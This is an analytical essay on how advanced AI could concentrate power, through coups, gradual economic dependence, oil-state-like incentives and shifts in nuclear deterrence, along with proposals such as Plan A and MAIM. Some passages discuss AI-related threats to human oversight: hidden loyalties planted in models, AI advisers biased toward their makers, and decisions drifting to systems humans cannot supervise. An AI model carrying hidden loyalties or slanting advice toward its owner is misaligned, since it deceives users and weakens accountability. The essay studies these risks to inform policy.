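Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of both scenarios, explains the agreement in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and trace the existing ones, expecting to find 98.5% of them. The chips go to data centres that both countries can inspect. Companies keep training and selling AI, but only up to a ceiling that rises at the same rate in both countries. In the mid-2030s, development pauses at about the level of the most gifted humans, and these systems then spend years working on how to make stronger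 ones safe. A secret project using the untraced 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to become dangerous.

Plan A addresses the risk of a coup by shrinking the gap between the leader and everyone else. Developers must publish their research methods, including the values they train into their models. This makes hidden loyalties harder to plant and lets other companies and countries catch up. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that he wished AI companies would automate other people's jobs first and their own last, the opposite of what they are doing now. Plan A also limits economic growth to one doubling a year. Alexander notes that if the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the United States would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years, which is the danger Davidson described.

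Under the plan, the leading country would restrain itself, and Kokotajlo argues that fear of a coup gives Americans a reason to accept this. A president can't use nuclear weapons to become a dictator, because they are of little use in domestic politics. But superintelligence would be useful at home as well as abroad, so citizens of the leading country have something to fear even if their own side wins.

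Kokotajlo's group puts the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 5% to 20%. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project announcement objected that the scenario doesn't consider a government takeover of the AI companies, which might happen if voters dislike the companies and officials come to believe that superintelligence is near. A takeover would put the most capable AI under one president's control and undo much of the dispersal that the plan is meant to achieve.

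Plan A would also concentrate some power. Two governments would control the world's supply of AI chips, and other countries would have little influence. Around 2040, once researchers were very confident that AI was fully aligned, they would give it the final say over nuclear weapons and similar means of force, so that it could refuse to serve anyone attempting a coup. No human could then seize power by force, but if the researchers were wrong about the AI, nobody could take that control back.

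## Gradual concentration through dependence on AI, without a seizure of power

Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, thinks power could become just as concentrated without a coup. Elections and courts would continue, but they would matter less and less because the people running the most capable AI would no longer need anyone else's cooperation. She argues this in 80,000 Hours' profile of the problem and in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi.

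Two other works describe much the same process. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) traces it through the economy, culture and the state. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares it to the effect of oil on countries that depend on it. All of these works start from the idea that governments and companies treat people well largely because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers.

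### From lost wages to dependence

Gradual concentration begins when AI can do most work better and more cheaply than people. According to Kulveit and colleagues, pay for labour has made up about 60% of American output for over a century, and consumers do about 70% of the spending. Most people therefore influence the economy both as workers who can strike or leave and as customers whom companies have to please. When earlier machines took over particular tasks, workers moved to others, but that won't be possible if AI can do those too. Although a government that locks up a worker cannot confiscate the ability to work, as Hadshar points out, automation could make that ability worthless.

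Income then moves from workers to the owners of AI and other capital. 80,000 Hours puts the world's spending on labour at about $50 trillion a year. If AI suppliers collected a tenth of that, they would take in $5 trillion, more than seven times the revenue of Walmart, the company with the largest revenue. Money would also buy more power than it does now, because a billionaire would mainly need chips to get a million AI workers, rather than having to find, persuade and coordinate a million people.

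Governments now have a financial reason to keep citizens healthy and educated, because those citizens earn more and pay more tax. In Hadshar's fictional scenario, AI companies provide most federal tax revenue by 2032. The president proposes to block a merger that would give one company control of 60% of the computing power behind American AI. The government's own AI systems, which run on that company's technology, forecast economic collapse and a Chinese victory if he blocks the merger, and the proposal is quietly dropped.

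By that stage, a government that breaks with its supplier risks losing its revenue and its ability to function at the same time. It can't easily go back to human staff, because people stop learning skills they expect AI to replace, often years before it does. A general strike also achieves nothing if the economy doesn't need the strikers' work.

Taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income would prevent poverty, but Kulveit and colleagues think it could make the political problem worse. Citizens who live on government payments depend on the state for their income and no longer have economic leverage over it.

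### How money, confusion and power grabs feed one another

80,000 Hours names three processes that could concentrate power: economic forces, interference with people's understanding of events, and deliberate power grabs. Its argument rests mostly on how these reinforce each other. Wealthy people can pay for lobbying, and their wealth makes a later power grab easier. People who can't tell what is happening won't organise against it, so the wealthy meet less resistance. Someone who takes control of a leading company or a government can use it to get richer and to control what everyone else hears.

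Gradual concentration can therefore also lead to a coup. A group that already had the money and controlled the information would need only a small coup to complete its hold on power, or none. Hadshar told Qureshi that she worries more about worlds in which powerful people are actively trying to concentrate power, and that she expects to live in one.

The damage to public understanding is the least studied of the three processes, and much of it could happen without anyone intending harm. Companies keep their capabilities secret for commercial reasons. Events may move too fast for anyone to follow without AI, and an AI adviser may favour its maker because of a mistake in its training. Kulveit and colleagues add that destructive ideologies used to die out when they ruined the communities that believed in them. This check on them would weaken if AI systems produced and spread most ideas.

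Qureshi objected that people would surely distrust what an AI told them about its owners. Hadshar replied that people believe plenty of what they read on the internet. She thinks blatant bias might be safer than mild bias, because people would stop using a blatantly biased system. She also worries less about the general public than about journalists and judges, whose job is to keep the powerful in check.

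In Hadshar's picture, Americans still vote, but the parties use AI from big technology companies to help choose their candidates, and end up with people the companies like. Hardly anyone has a job, so the candidates compete over who will pay voters the most. Voters grow richer and see little to complain about, while a small group decides foreign policy and what the country invests in.

Almost everyone would lose power in such a world, including most of today's elite, but Hadshar gives several reasons they might not prevent it. Wars and unemployment could distract them, change could outpace institutions that evolved over centuries, and the returns on capital could be so large that many powerful people would be content to get rich instead.

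### What oil states suggest

A government funded by oil has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, because its income doesn't depend on their work. Drago and Laine argue that AI would have a stronger effect, because an oil state still needs people to staff its army and ministries, and its oil will eventually run out. They also argue that governments would have no financial reason to fund schools, which is their answer to the common reply that parents will always want human teachers.

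Oil states have a more mixed record than the word "curse" implies, as *The Intelligence Curse* acknowledges. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of just over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Oman's ruler had reason to fear a revolt, and welfare spending was a way to avoid one. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect anyone from a state with AI surveillance and cheap drones.

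Norway did better still. It was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth over $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. This is more encouraging for rich democracies than the rest of the essay, although the Norwegian state has always needed Norwegians to run it.

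Drago and Laine suggest tracking where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If other revenue stayed the same, corporate taxes would have to grow 3.3-fold to reach Norway's share and 23-fold to reach Saudi Arabia's. By this measure, the average OECD member was far from the curse, especially since the 11.5% came from companies of every kind.

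### Does any human end up in control?

80,000 Hours defines the problem as one where some humans hold power even in the extreme case. Drago and Laine expect the powerful actors to be "likely human-controlled (at least for a while)". Kulveit and colleagues think nobody may be in control in the end.

Their reason is competition. A company whose managers check every decision will lose business to one that lets its AI decide immediately, so managers who want to survive delegate more and more. Generals and ministers face the same pressure from foreign rivals. They all keep their titles, but the decisions come from systems too fast and complicated for them to supervise. This could happen even if no AI plotted against anyone and each system did exactly what its user asked.

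Competition may not keep power dispersed. Having several evenly matched suppliers makes it harder for any one of them to dictate to a government, but they also push one another to hand decisions over to AI. A monopolist could move more slowly and keep a person in charge. Compared with a large lead, a close race therefore makes the outcome Hadshar fears less likely and the one Kulveit and colleagues fear more likely.

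In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine expect several competing powers and a slower transition than in *AI 2027*, partly because robots will take time to build. The curse they describe could happen with one dominant power or several, because ten companies that don't need workers have no more reason to pay them than one would.

### Competition between models, concentration in chips

The market for AI models doesn't look like a monopoly. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from nine in January 2024. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% over the same period. The number of developers offering the best performance at some price rose from two to eight over three years, and each typically kept that position for only a few months. If prices keep falling this fast, much of what employers save on wages will go to them or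 their customers, not to AI developers.

Far fewer companies supply the chips and cloud computing that AI runs on. In 2023 Nvidia had about 90% of the market for AI chips, and three companies had 74% of the cloud computing market. The OECD warns that companies active at several levels of the AI supply chain can favour their own products, tie customers in and lobby for rules that suit them, even while model prices fall. It also lists selective access to the most capable models as a risk to competition.

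*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) reports that closed models take about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue on OpenRouter, a service that lets customers send requests to many companies' models through one connection. OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market and leaves out chatbot subscriptions, so these widely quoted figures may not show that closed models dominate the whole market. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) cites the figures and explains them by saying that closed-model developers lock customers in.

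On OpenRouter, closed models cost six times as much on average, and open ones usually matched their performance within three to six months. Nagle and Yue could not tell whether customers stayed with closed models because of switching costs, trust in the brand or wariness of foreign models, so lock-in is only one possible explanation. Nagle told MIT Sloan that OpenRouter attracts people unusually willing to try open models, so closed models' share elsewhere may have been even higher.

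These figures cover May to September 2025 and are badly out of date for usage. By the summer of 2026, open-weight models accounted for 69% of the text that OpenRouter's customers processed, according to the investor Tom Tunguz, who counted only models he could classify. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) shows a similar shift on another such service, where four Chinese developers of open-weight models increased their share of volume from 11% in April to 36% in July. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that the open-weight share reached 62% on 22 August.

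Revenue has shifted much less. In July the four Chinese developers received 8.6% of spending on Vercel's service, while Anthropic received 65% while handling 30% of the volume. Customers send routine work to cheap models and pay a high price for the hardest work. Price competition therefore protects customers well when many models are good enough for the work, but less well when only the leader's model is.

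Usage on both services makes switching look easier than it generally is, because people choose these services in order to switch between models. A Vercel customer can change models by editing one line of code, while a bank that has retrained its staff and rebuilt its procedures around one supplier has far more to change. When Fable 5 returned in July after its suspension, its use on Vercel's service immediately returned to its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it were new. Teams could evidently do without it, but it had been on sale for only three days before the suspension, so hardly anyone had had time to depend on it.

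*Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) describes how American firms outside these services are also trying Chinese models. The government could ban such models, which might make the country safer from China but would also leave American firms more dependent on a few domestic suppliers.

Total AI use among Vercel's customers doubled between May and July. But a company can use a lot of AI without depending on it. The OECD thinks broad productivity gains will probably come only when companies build AI into their core work, which may be slow because they also have to reorganise and invest in data and skills. A company that has done this will find it much harder to change supplier or go back to working without AI.

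| Step | Evidence by late 2026 | What would be a clearer sign |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces labour | Adoption is visible, mass replacement is not | Labour's share of output falls well below 60% and stays there |
| Income moves to the owners of AI | Chips and cloud computing have few suppliers, but model prices are falling | Suppliers keep high profits even where rivals sell comparable products |
| Governments rely on AI suppliers for revenue | Conjecture | AI companies pay as large a share of taxes as oil does in Norway |
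| The public loses track of events | Conjecture | Courts and legislators can check official claims only with the supplier's own AI |
| Reversal becomes costly | Some customers switch models easily, and nobody has tested a government | A government gives way because it can't replace a supplier |

### Reasons power may stay dispersed

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to change society slowly even if its abilities improve quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity. Someone has to turn a new ability into a product, people have to learn to use the product, and organisations and laws have to adapt to it. Each stage limits how fast AI can spread, and a more capable model doesn't remove that limit. American air traffic control still uses mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are well known.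 Slow adoption gives voters, regulators and unions many chances to intervene.

The economic data so far fit this view. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan cite average economic growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and pay even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. But healthy wages can't settle the dispute, because the gradual-disempowerment theory also predicts good economic news at first. In a simple model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while people are still needed for the remaining tasks, then collapse shortly before automation is complete.

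*AI is not normal technology*, a reply, argues that a transformation can be slow and still differ in kind from earlier ones. This seems right. If AI eventually does most work, people will lose their leverage whether adoption takes five years or fifty. But fifty years would include a dozen presidential elections, and might leave time to pass laws that are impossible to pass in a panic. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim to know what lies beyond the period they describe. According to Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they also count rising inequality and concentration of power among the most pressing risks of AI, so they dispute the speed of change and the remedy more than the direction of change.

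80,000 Hours gives its own reasons why the worry may be mistaken:

- AI may never become that powerful, especially at persuasion and AI research.
- Automated research may speed itself up only a little, so that no developer gets far ahead.
- Existing institutions may tax the gains, spread them and prevent abuse, since voters, officials and the press will fight to keep their power.
- If people distrust AI, they will deploy less of it, and anyone planning a power grab will fear that the AI might turn on them.

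*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that the gradual accounts all assume uninterrupted technological progress, so an interruption would undermine them all. Having no developer far ahead is a weaker defence against gradual concentration than against a sudden takeover, because people can lose their leverage as workers anyway. Distrust of AI protects people only while AI remains unreliable, so making it trustworthy would remove that protection.

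The argument from institutions seems the best of the four. Voters don't need economic leverage to elect someone who will tax AI companies, as long as elections still decide who governs. AI could also help voters by making governments more transparent or giving ordinary people advice as good as a minister gets. But institutions may act too late. The OECD makes the same point about competition policy, where acting early may hamper innovation but waiting may allow the concentration to become permanent.

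Governments could also restrict AI too much. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that stopping dangerous AI from spreading would require licences for new models and limits on open-weight ones, and that officials would then control what companies and researchers may publish. They would rather make hospitals, power grids and other targets harder to attack, which requires no such control.

### When market power becomes political dominance

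A company with ordinary market power can overcharge its customers, shut out competitors and lobby for favourable laws, but a government can still tax it, fine it or break it up, and voters can replace that government. A company has political dominance when it can get its way on public questions even against a determined government, and removing it would do so much damage that nobody dares to try. Size alone doesn't show which kind of power a company has, since a dominant supplier of office software may be very rich and still lose in court.

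By this standard, the leading AI companies of 2026 have market power. Anthropic obeyed the Commerce Department's June directive within hours. The government could issue it without disrupting tax collection or pension payments because it didn't need the model for either. If the same directive had gone to a company that provided a third of federal revenue and ran the Treasury's computers, the law would have been the same, but officials would first have had to work out what would stop working, and they might have needed the company's own AI to find out.

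Another test is whether policy changes when an election brings in a government with different views on AI. If it doesn't, that could be because the old policy was sensible. It would be more worrying if ministers wanted to change it and found that they couldn't. Outsiders may have trouble telling these cases apart, since a minister who has given in to a supplier has good reason to say he agrees with the policy.

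A government could measure its dependence more directly by doing without its main AI supplier for a day, as companies practise restoring their data from backups. It would learn which services stopped, whether a second supplier could take over and whether any of its staff still knew how to do the work. The drill would disrupt little while few services depend on AI. A government that finds it too disruptive to attempt is already heavily dependent on its supplier.

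## The American atomic monopoly and what rivals might do about an AI leader

From July 1945 to August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. It did not use them to dominate the world, but for most of those four years it had few bombs and no reliable way to deliver them, so it never had the chance of an easy victory. Its restraint is therefore weak evidence that an AI leader would not dominate the world. Several of an AI leader's rivals would also already have nuclear weapons, an obstacle America did not face in 1945.

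### Few bombs and fewer bombers

Declassified figures show how small the American arsenal was at first.

| Year | American bombs | Soviet bombs |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |

The early bombs weighed nearly five tonnes each, and about 40 people needed two days to assemble one. In 1948 the air force had only about 30 aircraft adapted to carry them, and these could not reach most Soviet targets without foreign bases. When Stalin blockaded Berlin that year, President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but the planes were not equipped for atomic weapons.

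In May 1949, a military committee led by General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned US atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%. But the committee did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender, and it thought the Red Army could still advance into western Europe.

### Proposals to share the bomb or strike first

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for international control of atomic energy. A new agency would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear production, starting with the uranium mines, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first. It also objected to losing its veto, and the plan failed.

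The order of the steps was probably the hardest problem. The Soviet Union would have had to accept inspection and stop its own programme while America still had the only bombs. An AI leader that offers to share control once its rivals stop competing would give them the same reason to refuse.

Other Americans wanted to keep the monopoly by force. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were realistic, it would destroy any untrusted country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured an early attack. In Britain, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control. Truman publicly rejected preventive war in 1950.

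The American monopoly ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given the Soviets a detailed description of the bomb in 1945. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Finding uranium and building reactors still took most of the four years between Fuchs's description and the test.

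### Why the monopoly did not become dominance

The first of three common explanations is that the United States could not have won easily. This is convincing for the period up to 1948, when it had at most 50 bombs and had sent most of its wartime army home.

The second is that American leaders chose not to try. They did not want to start another war or be seen as the aggressor, and they doubted that the public would tolerate a surprise attack. The best evidence for this is that the United States still did not attack in 1953, after the monopoly had ended, when it had more than 1,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had roughly a tenth as many. But by then the Soviet Union could have retaliated against American allies, so restraint was also prudent.

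The third explanation is that American officials misjudged how long the lead would last. Groves had suggested that the Soviet Union might need up to 20 years to build a bomb. In July 1949, the month before the first Soviet test, the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for it. Two of the government's leading scientific advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had come much closer in 1944, when they warned that a capable country could catch up in three or four years. Officials who expected a longer monopoly had less reason to hurry, which may help explain why they built so few bombs in 1946 and 1947. This misjudgment doesn't explain why they held back after the Soviet test, when their rival had only a handful of bombs.

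The United States seems to have been mostly unable to use its atomic monopoly to defeat the Soviet Union in the early years, and to have mostly chosen not to in the later ones. This history is weak evidence about what an AI leader would do if it could win easily, because American leaders only ever turned down a hard war with an uncertain outcome.

### Bostrom's use of the case, and how AI differs

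In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that the United States may have had a decisive strategic advantage in these years, or been able to gain one. He says it could have tried to create a singleton either by building up its arsenal and threatening to destroy any rival's nuclear programme, or by trading its monopoly for a strong world government without vetoes. He uses the case to ask whether an actor able to dominate the world would do so. The Harmon report suggests that the first option would have been harder than it sounds.

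AI differs from the bomb in ways that could help a leader. AI can speed up AI research, whereas an atomic bomb does not help its owner design a better one. The United States also needed years to build its arsenal, but a developer can run many copies of a new model as soon as it has the chips. The bomb could give its owner power only through violence or the threat of it. AI can also do so through trade, so a leader unwilling to start a war could still become dominant.

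An AI lead is also easier to hide. American aircraft detected fallout from the Soviet test within days, but internal deployment leaves nothing comparable to detect. But anyone who steals a finished model can use it at once if they have enough chips, whereas Fuchs's information was useless without plutonium. Several competing companies hold the American lead in AI, while the government owned every American bomb.

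### Why a first strike would have to be almost perfect

Nuclear deterrence depends on a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argue that AI probably won't take this ability away from a major nuclear power. As long as such a power can retaliate, even a state with much better AI cannot force it to give up its territory or government.

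An attacker might prevent retaliation by destroying all the other side's weapons at once, disabling the command systems that order their use, or shooting down the missiles that remain. AI could help with all three. For example, it could combine data from thousands of sensors to search for submarines, or pick out mobile missile launchers in satellite images.

But the search is extremely hard. Seawater blocks radar, and the oceans cover tens of millions of square miles. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so failing to find one could ruin the attack. A defender can also hide launchers under netting or in tunnels and use cheap decoys, so it doesn't need AI as good as the attacker's.

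An attacker can't rehearse on the real target. A trial cyberattack on a nuclear command network could look like the start of a war, and a simulation would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a highly secret system. A president would have to launch hundreds of warheads based on an AI's assessment of where every Chinese weapon was.

*Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (80,000 Hours, 2026) considers a first strike that is 95% effective. If the target had 300 warheads, about 15 would survive, and most leaders would not accept that risk. Even if each of 300 hidden weapons had only a 1% chance of surviving, independent of the others, the chance of destroying them all would be about 5%. For a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.965% chance of destroying each one. Real failures would not be independent, since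 a decoy that fooled the AI once might fool it many times.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how much a state must value victory before a first strike becomes worthwhile:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

I is the cost of the attack, D is the damage from retaliation if the attack fails, and π is the probability of complete success. If I is 1 and D is 100, a 95% chance of complete success makes the attack worthwhile for a prize worth more than about 6. With a 1% chance, the prize would have to be worth more than 10,000. A strike that is certain to destroy 95% of the weapons is like the second case, because its chance of complete success is close to zero.

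The paper argues that a race to AGI is less stable than a nuclear standoff because the loser would have no second strike. This follows only if the winner dominates in every domain, which Winter-Levy and Lalwani dispute. A country that lost the race would still have its nuclear-armed submarines and could use them to retaliate.

Strategists disagree about whether it matters to stop most, but not all, of an enemy's nuclear weapons. Many academics think that it would still be a catastrophe if a tenth of them got through, so improving the odds achieves little. American policy has long rested on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A leader who takes the second view might make bolder threats once AI had improved his odds, even if he never meant to strike first.

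### Cyberattacks and very fast progress

Winter-Levy thinks cyberattacks on command systems are the most plausible way for AI to weaken deterrence, and the hardest to assess. An attack might delay a response while the attacker hunted for launchers and submarines. But disabling a government's communications may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions to follow if the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system, Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if its leaders were killed.

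The other caveat is that deterrence is at risk if AI improves an attacker's abilities faster than the defender can adapt. Filling the ocean with sensors would be slow and visible, but rivals might not see a sudden improvement in how a state analyses data it already collects. Armed forces would still need time to test a new capability and change their plans. But Lalwani accepts that very fast progress could change the conclusion, and both think governments should prepare for it.

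A false belief that deterrence was failing could also be dangerous, because states that feared a first strike might put their forces on higher alert or give local commanders authority to launch, making accidents more likely. LawAI argues that if AGI leaves deterrence intact, the winner of the race won't rule the world, and that if AGI undermines deterrence, the race endangers everyone.

### Could cheap engineering defeat deterrence?

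Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that nuclear weapons have been safe from attack because countering them costs too much, not because physics prevents it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the defender has to spend ten times as much as the attacker to keep up. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could make military equipment about ten times cheaper to develop and build. The leading country could then afford radar satellites and underwater drones to track submarines, as well as tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, while its rival still paid the old prices.

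Pimpale's figures don't quite support this. In his example, missile defence becomes worthwhile when the price of an interceptor falls to $100,000, a hundredfold reduction. A tenfold reduction would bring it only to $1 million, the price of the missile, and decoys would still be much cheaper. He also cites the accounts of two American rocket companies. If AI eliminated all their spending on research and administration, 31% to 51% of their costs would remain, so total costs would fall only two- to threefold. He expects further savings from cheaper parts and automated production work, but these would have to be very large for the total reduction to be tenfold.

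He is right that the defender's position could worsen over a decade even if no single invention defeats it. More accurate missiles could also carry smaller warheads, and he estimates that a disarming strike might then kill tens of thousands instead of millions. That would weaken one of the restraints that held American leaders back in the early Cold War.

### What nuclear weapons do not protect

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons. The others must rely on allies or on the AI leader's restraint. Nuclear weapons are also no use against a coup inside the leading country, or against a company that other governments have come to depend on.

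Nuclear weapons protect very poor countries from very rich ones. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's output, yet they have had little success making it do what they want. So even a hundredfold economic gap, like the one in RAND's simulation, would not necessarily give the leader control over a nuclear-armed follower. But a nuclear threat is believable only when the stakes are very high, so North Korea can use its bombs to deter an invasion but not to make anyone buy its software or sell it chips.

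### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, proposed that states threaten sabotage to deter one another from seeking dominance through AI. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They assume that no great power would wait quietly while a rival built superintelligence, since the rival might lose control of it or use it to take control of the world.

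A state would begin by spying on its rival's projects. If it saw a bid for dominance, it could secretly interfere with training, then launch open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres or power plants. Each side would know that the other could do this, so neither would gain by racing ahead. To make the threat less dangerous, governments would discuss in advance which projects they considered intolerable, allow inspections, and put data centres far from cities.

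Despite its name, MAIM is quite different from nuclear deterrence. Under mutually assured destruction, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens to strike before its rival has attacked anyone. This is closer to what Groves suggested in 1946, except that both sides could do it.

### Unclear red lines

For such threats to work, each side needs some idea of what will provoke an attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics who say there is no red line by proposing fully autonomous AI research as one. They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise, since American generals have never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has tested them.

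David Abecassis objects that AI doing its own research might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put this process at months or years, and that inspections would let states agree on earlier red lines.

The problem may instead be that AI takes over research gradually. A rival government would have to decide whether to act when AI led 50%, 90% or 99% of the work. It would have to rely on figures, such as Anthropic's 26%, that the developer produces and might not publish. Ambiguity about when a government would respond works for attacks on power grids because everyone can see a blackout.

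### Hidden progress

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that states can't see one another's progress well enough for deterrence to work. Chips and data centres are fairly easy to count, but much progress comes from better algorithms, which are harder to observe. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Intelligence agencies would also have to watch many laboratories at once, and their spies might steal the technology they were sent to monitor.

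An intelligence agency might let a rival become dominant by missing its breakthrough, or start a war by mistaking an ordinary cloud computing project for a bid for superintelligence. False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance of being close to superintelligence in a given year, and the agency would detect this 90% of the time but would also raise a false alarm in 10% of the years when the rival was not close. About two in three alarms would then be false.

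Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that fear of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections. The first point is correct, but it doesn't show that threats reduce the danger. A developer that expects rivals to attack if they see it succeeding has more reason to hide its progress. Whether MAIM leads to openness or secrecy probably depends on whether governments agree on inspections before they start making threats.

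### Escalation

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the threat is credible. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He and two RAND colleagues had earlier warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watched the other with growing suspicion. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that developers may learn to protect themselves against hackers and saboteurs, which would leave rivals able to threaten only missile attacks.

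Mazarr's group also questioned whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, since a state that carries on with its project loses it only if the attack succeeds, whereas giving it up makes the loss certain. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still help, because protecting a project would slow it down and a state that refused all inspections would reveal its intentions. They accept that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals. They argue that superintelligence creates this danger and that an agreed sequence of milder steps reduces it.

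Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and might do so again if it saw a rival's AI improving itself explosively. States are therefore most likely to act when progress is very fast and visible, but fast progress inside a company may be the hardest to see.

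Mazarr proposes instead that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes and make their own harder to destroy by dispersing and concealing equipment and keeping spare capacity. Frelinger and Mueller make a similar proposal, based on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. This approach is nearly the opposite of MAIM, which requires AI projects to stay visible and vulnerable. A leader that followed Mazarr's advice would fear a first strike less, but its rivals would also find it harder to stop a bid for dominance.

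### When there is no moment to act

Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others. No single advance would let a country dominate the rest, so rivals would never face a sudden emergency that tempted them to attack. He finds this reassuring, and it probably makes war less likely.

Gradual gains also make a lead harder to stop. In the earlier illustration of Davidson's argument, the leader's share of world output grows by only about half a percentage point a year for the first 15 years. A government is unlikely to risk nuclear war over a gain that small, especially while its own people are getting richer. The same reasoning applies each year, so rivals could decide sensibly every time and still end up with almost no share of world output.

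The leader could spend part of its growing income on satellites and interceptors, both of which the United States already plans to build. A nuclear-armed follower might feel safe while this happened, since nobody would be threatening its territory and there would be ordinary reasons for building these systems. By the time they threatened the follower's ability to retaliate, it might be too late to sabotage the leader's AI, because the leader would already have the models it needed.

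Rivals could instead agree on limits for things they can count. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 200 interceptors each, later reduced to 100, and lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. If a leader exceeded a similar limit on interceptors or tracking satellites, a follower would have a clear sign that its deterrent was in danger, without having to judge how good anyone's AI was. As Pimpale points out, a country that is well ahead has no reason to sign a treaty that helps only its rival, so rivals would need to negotiate one before either has a large lead.
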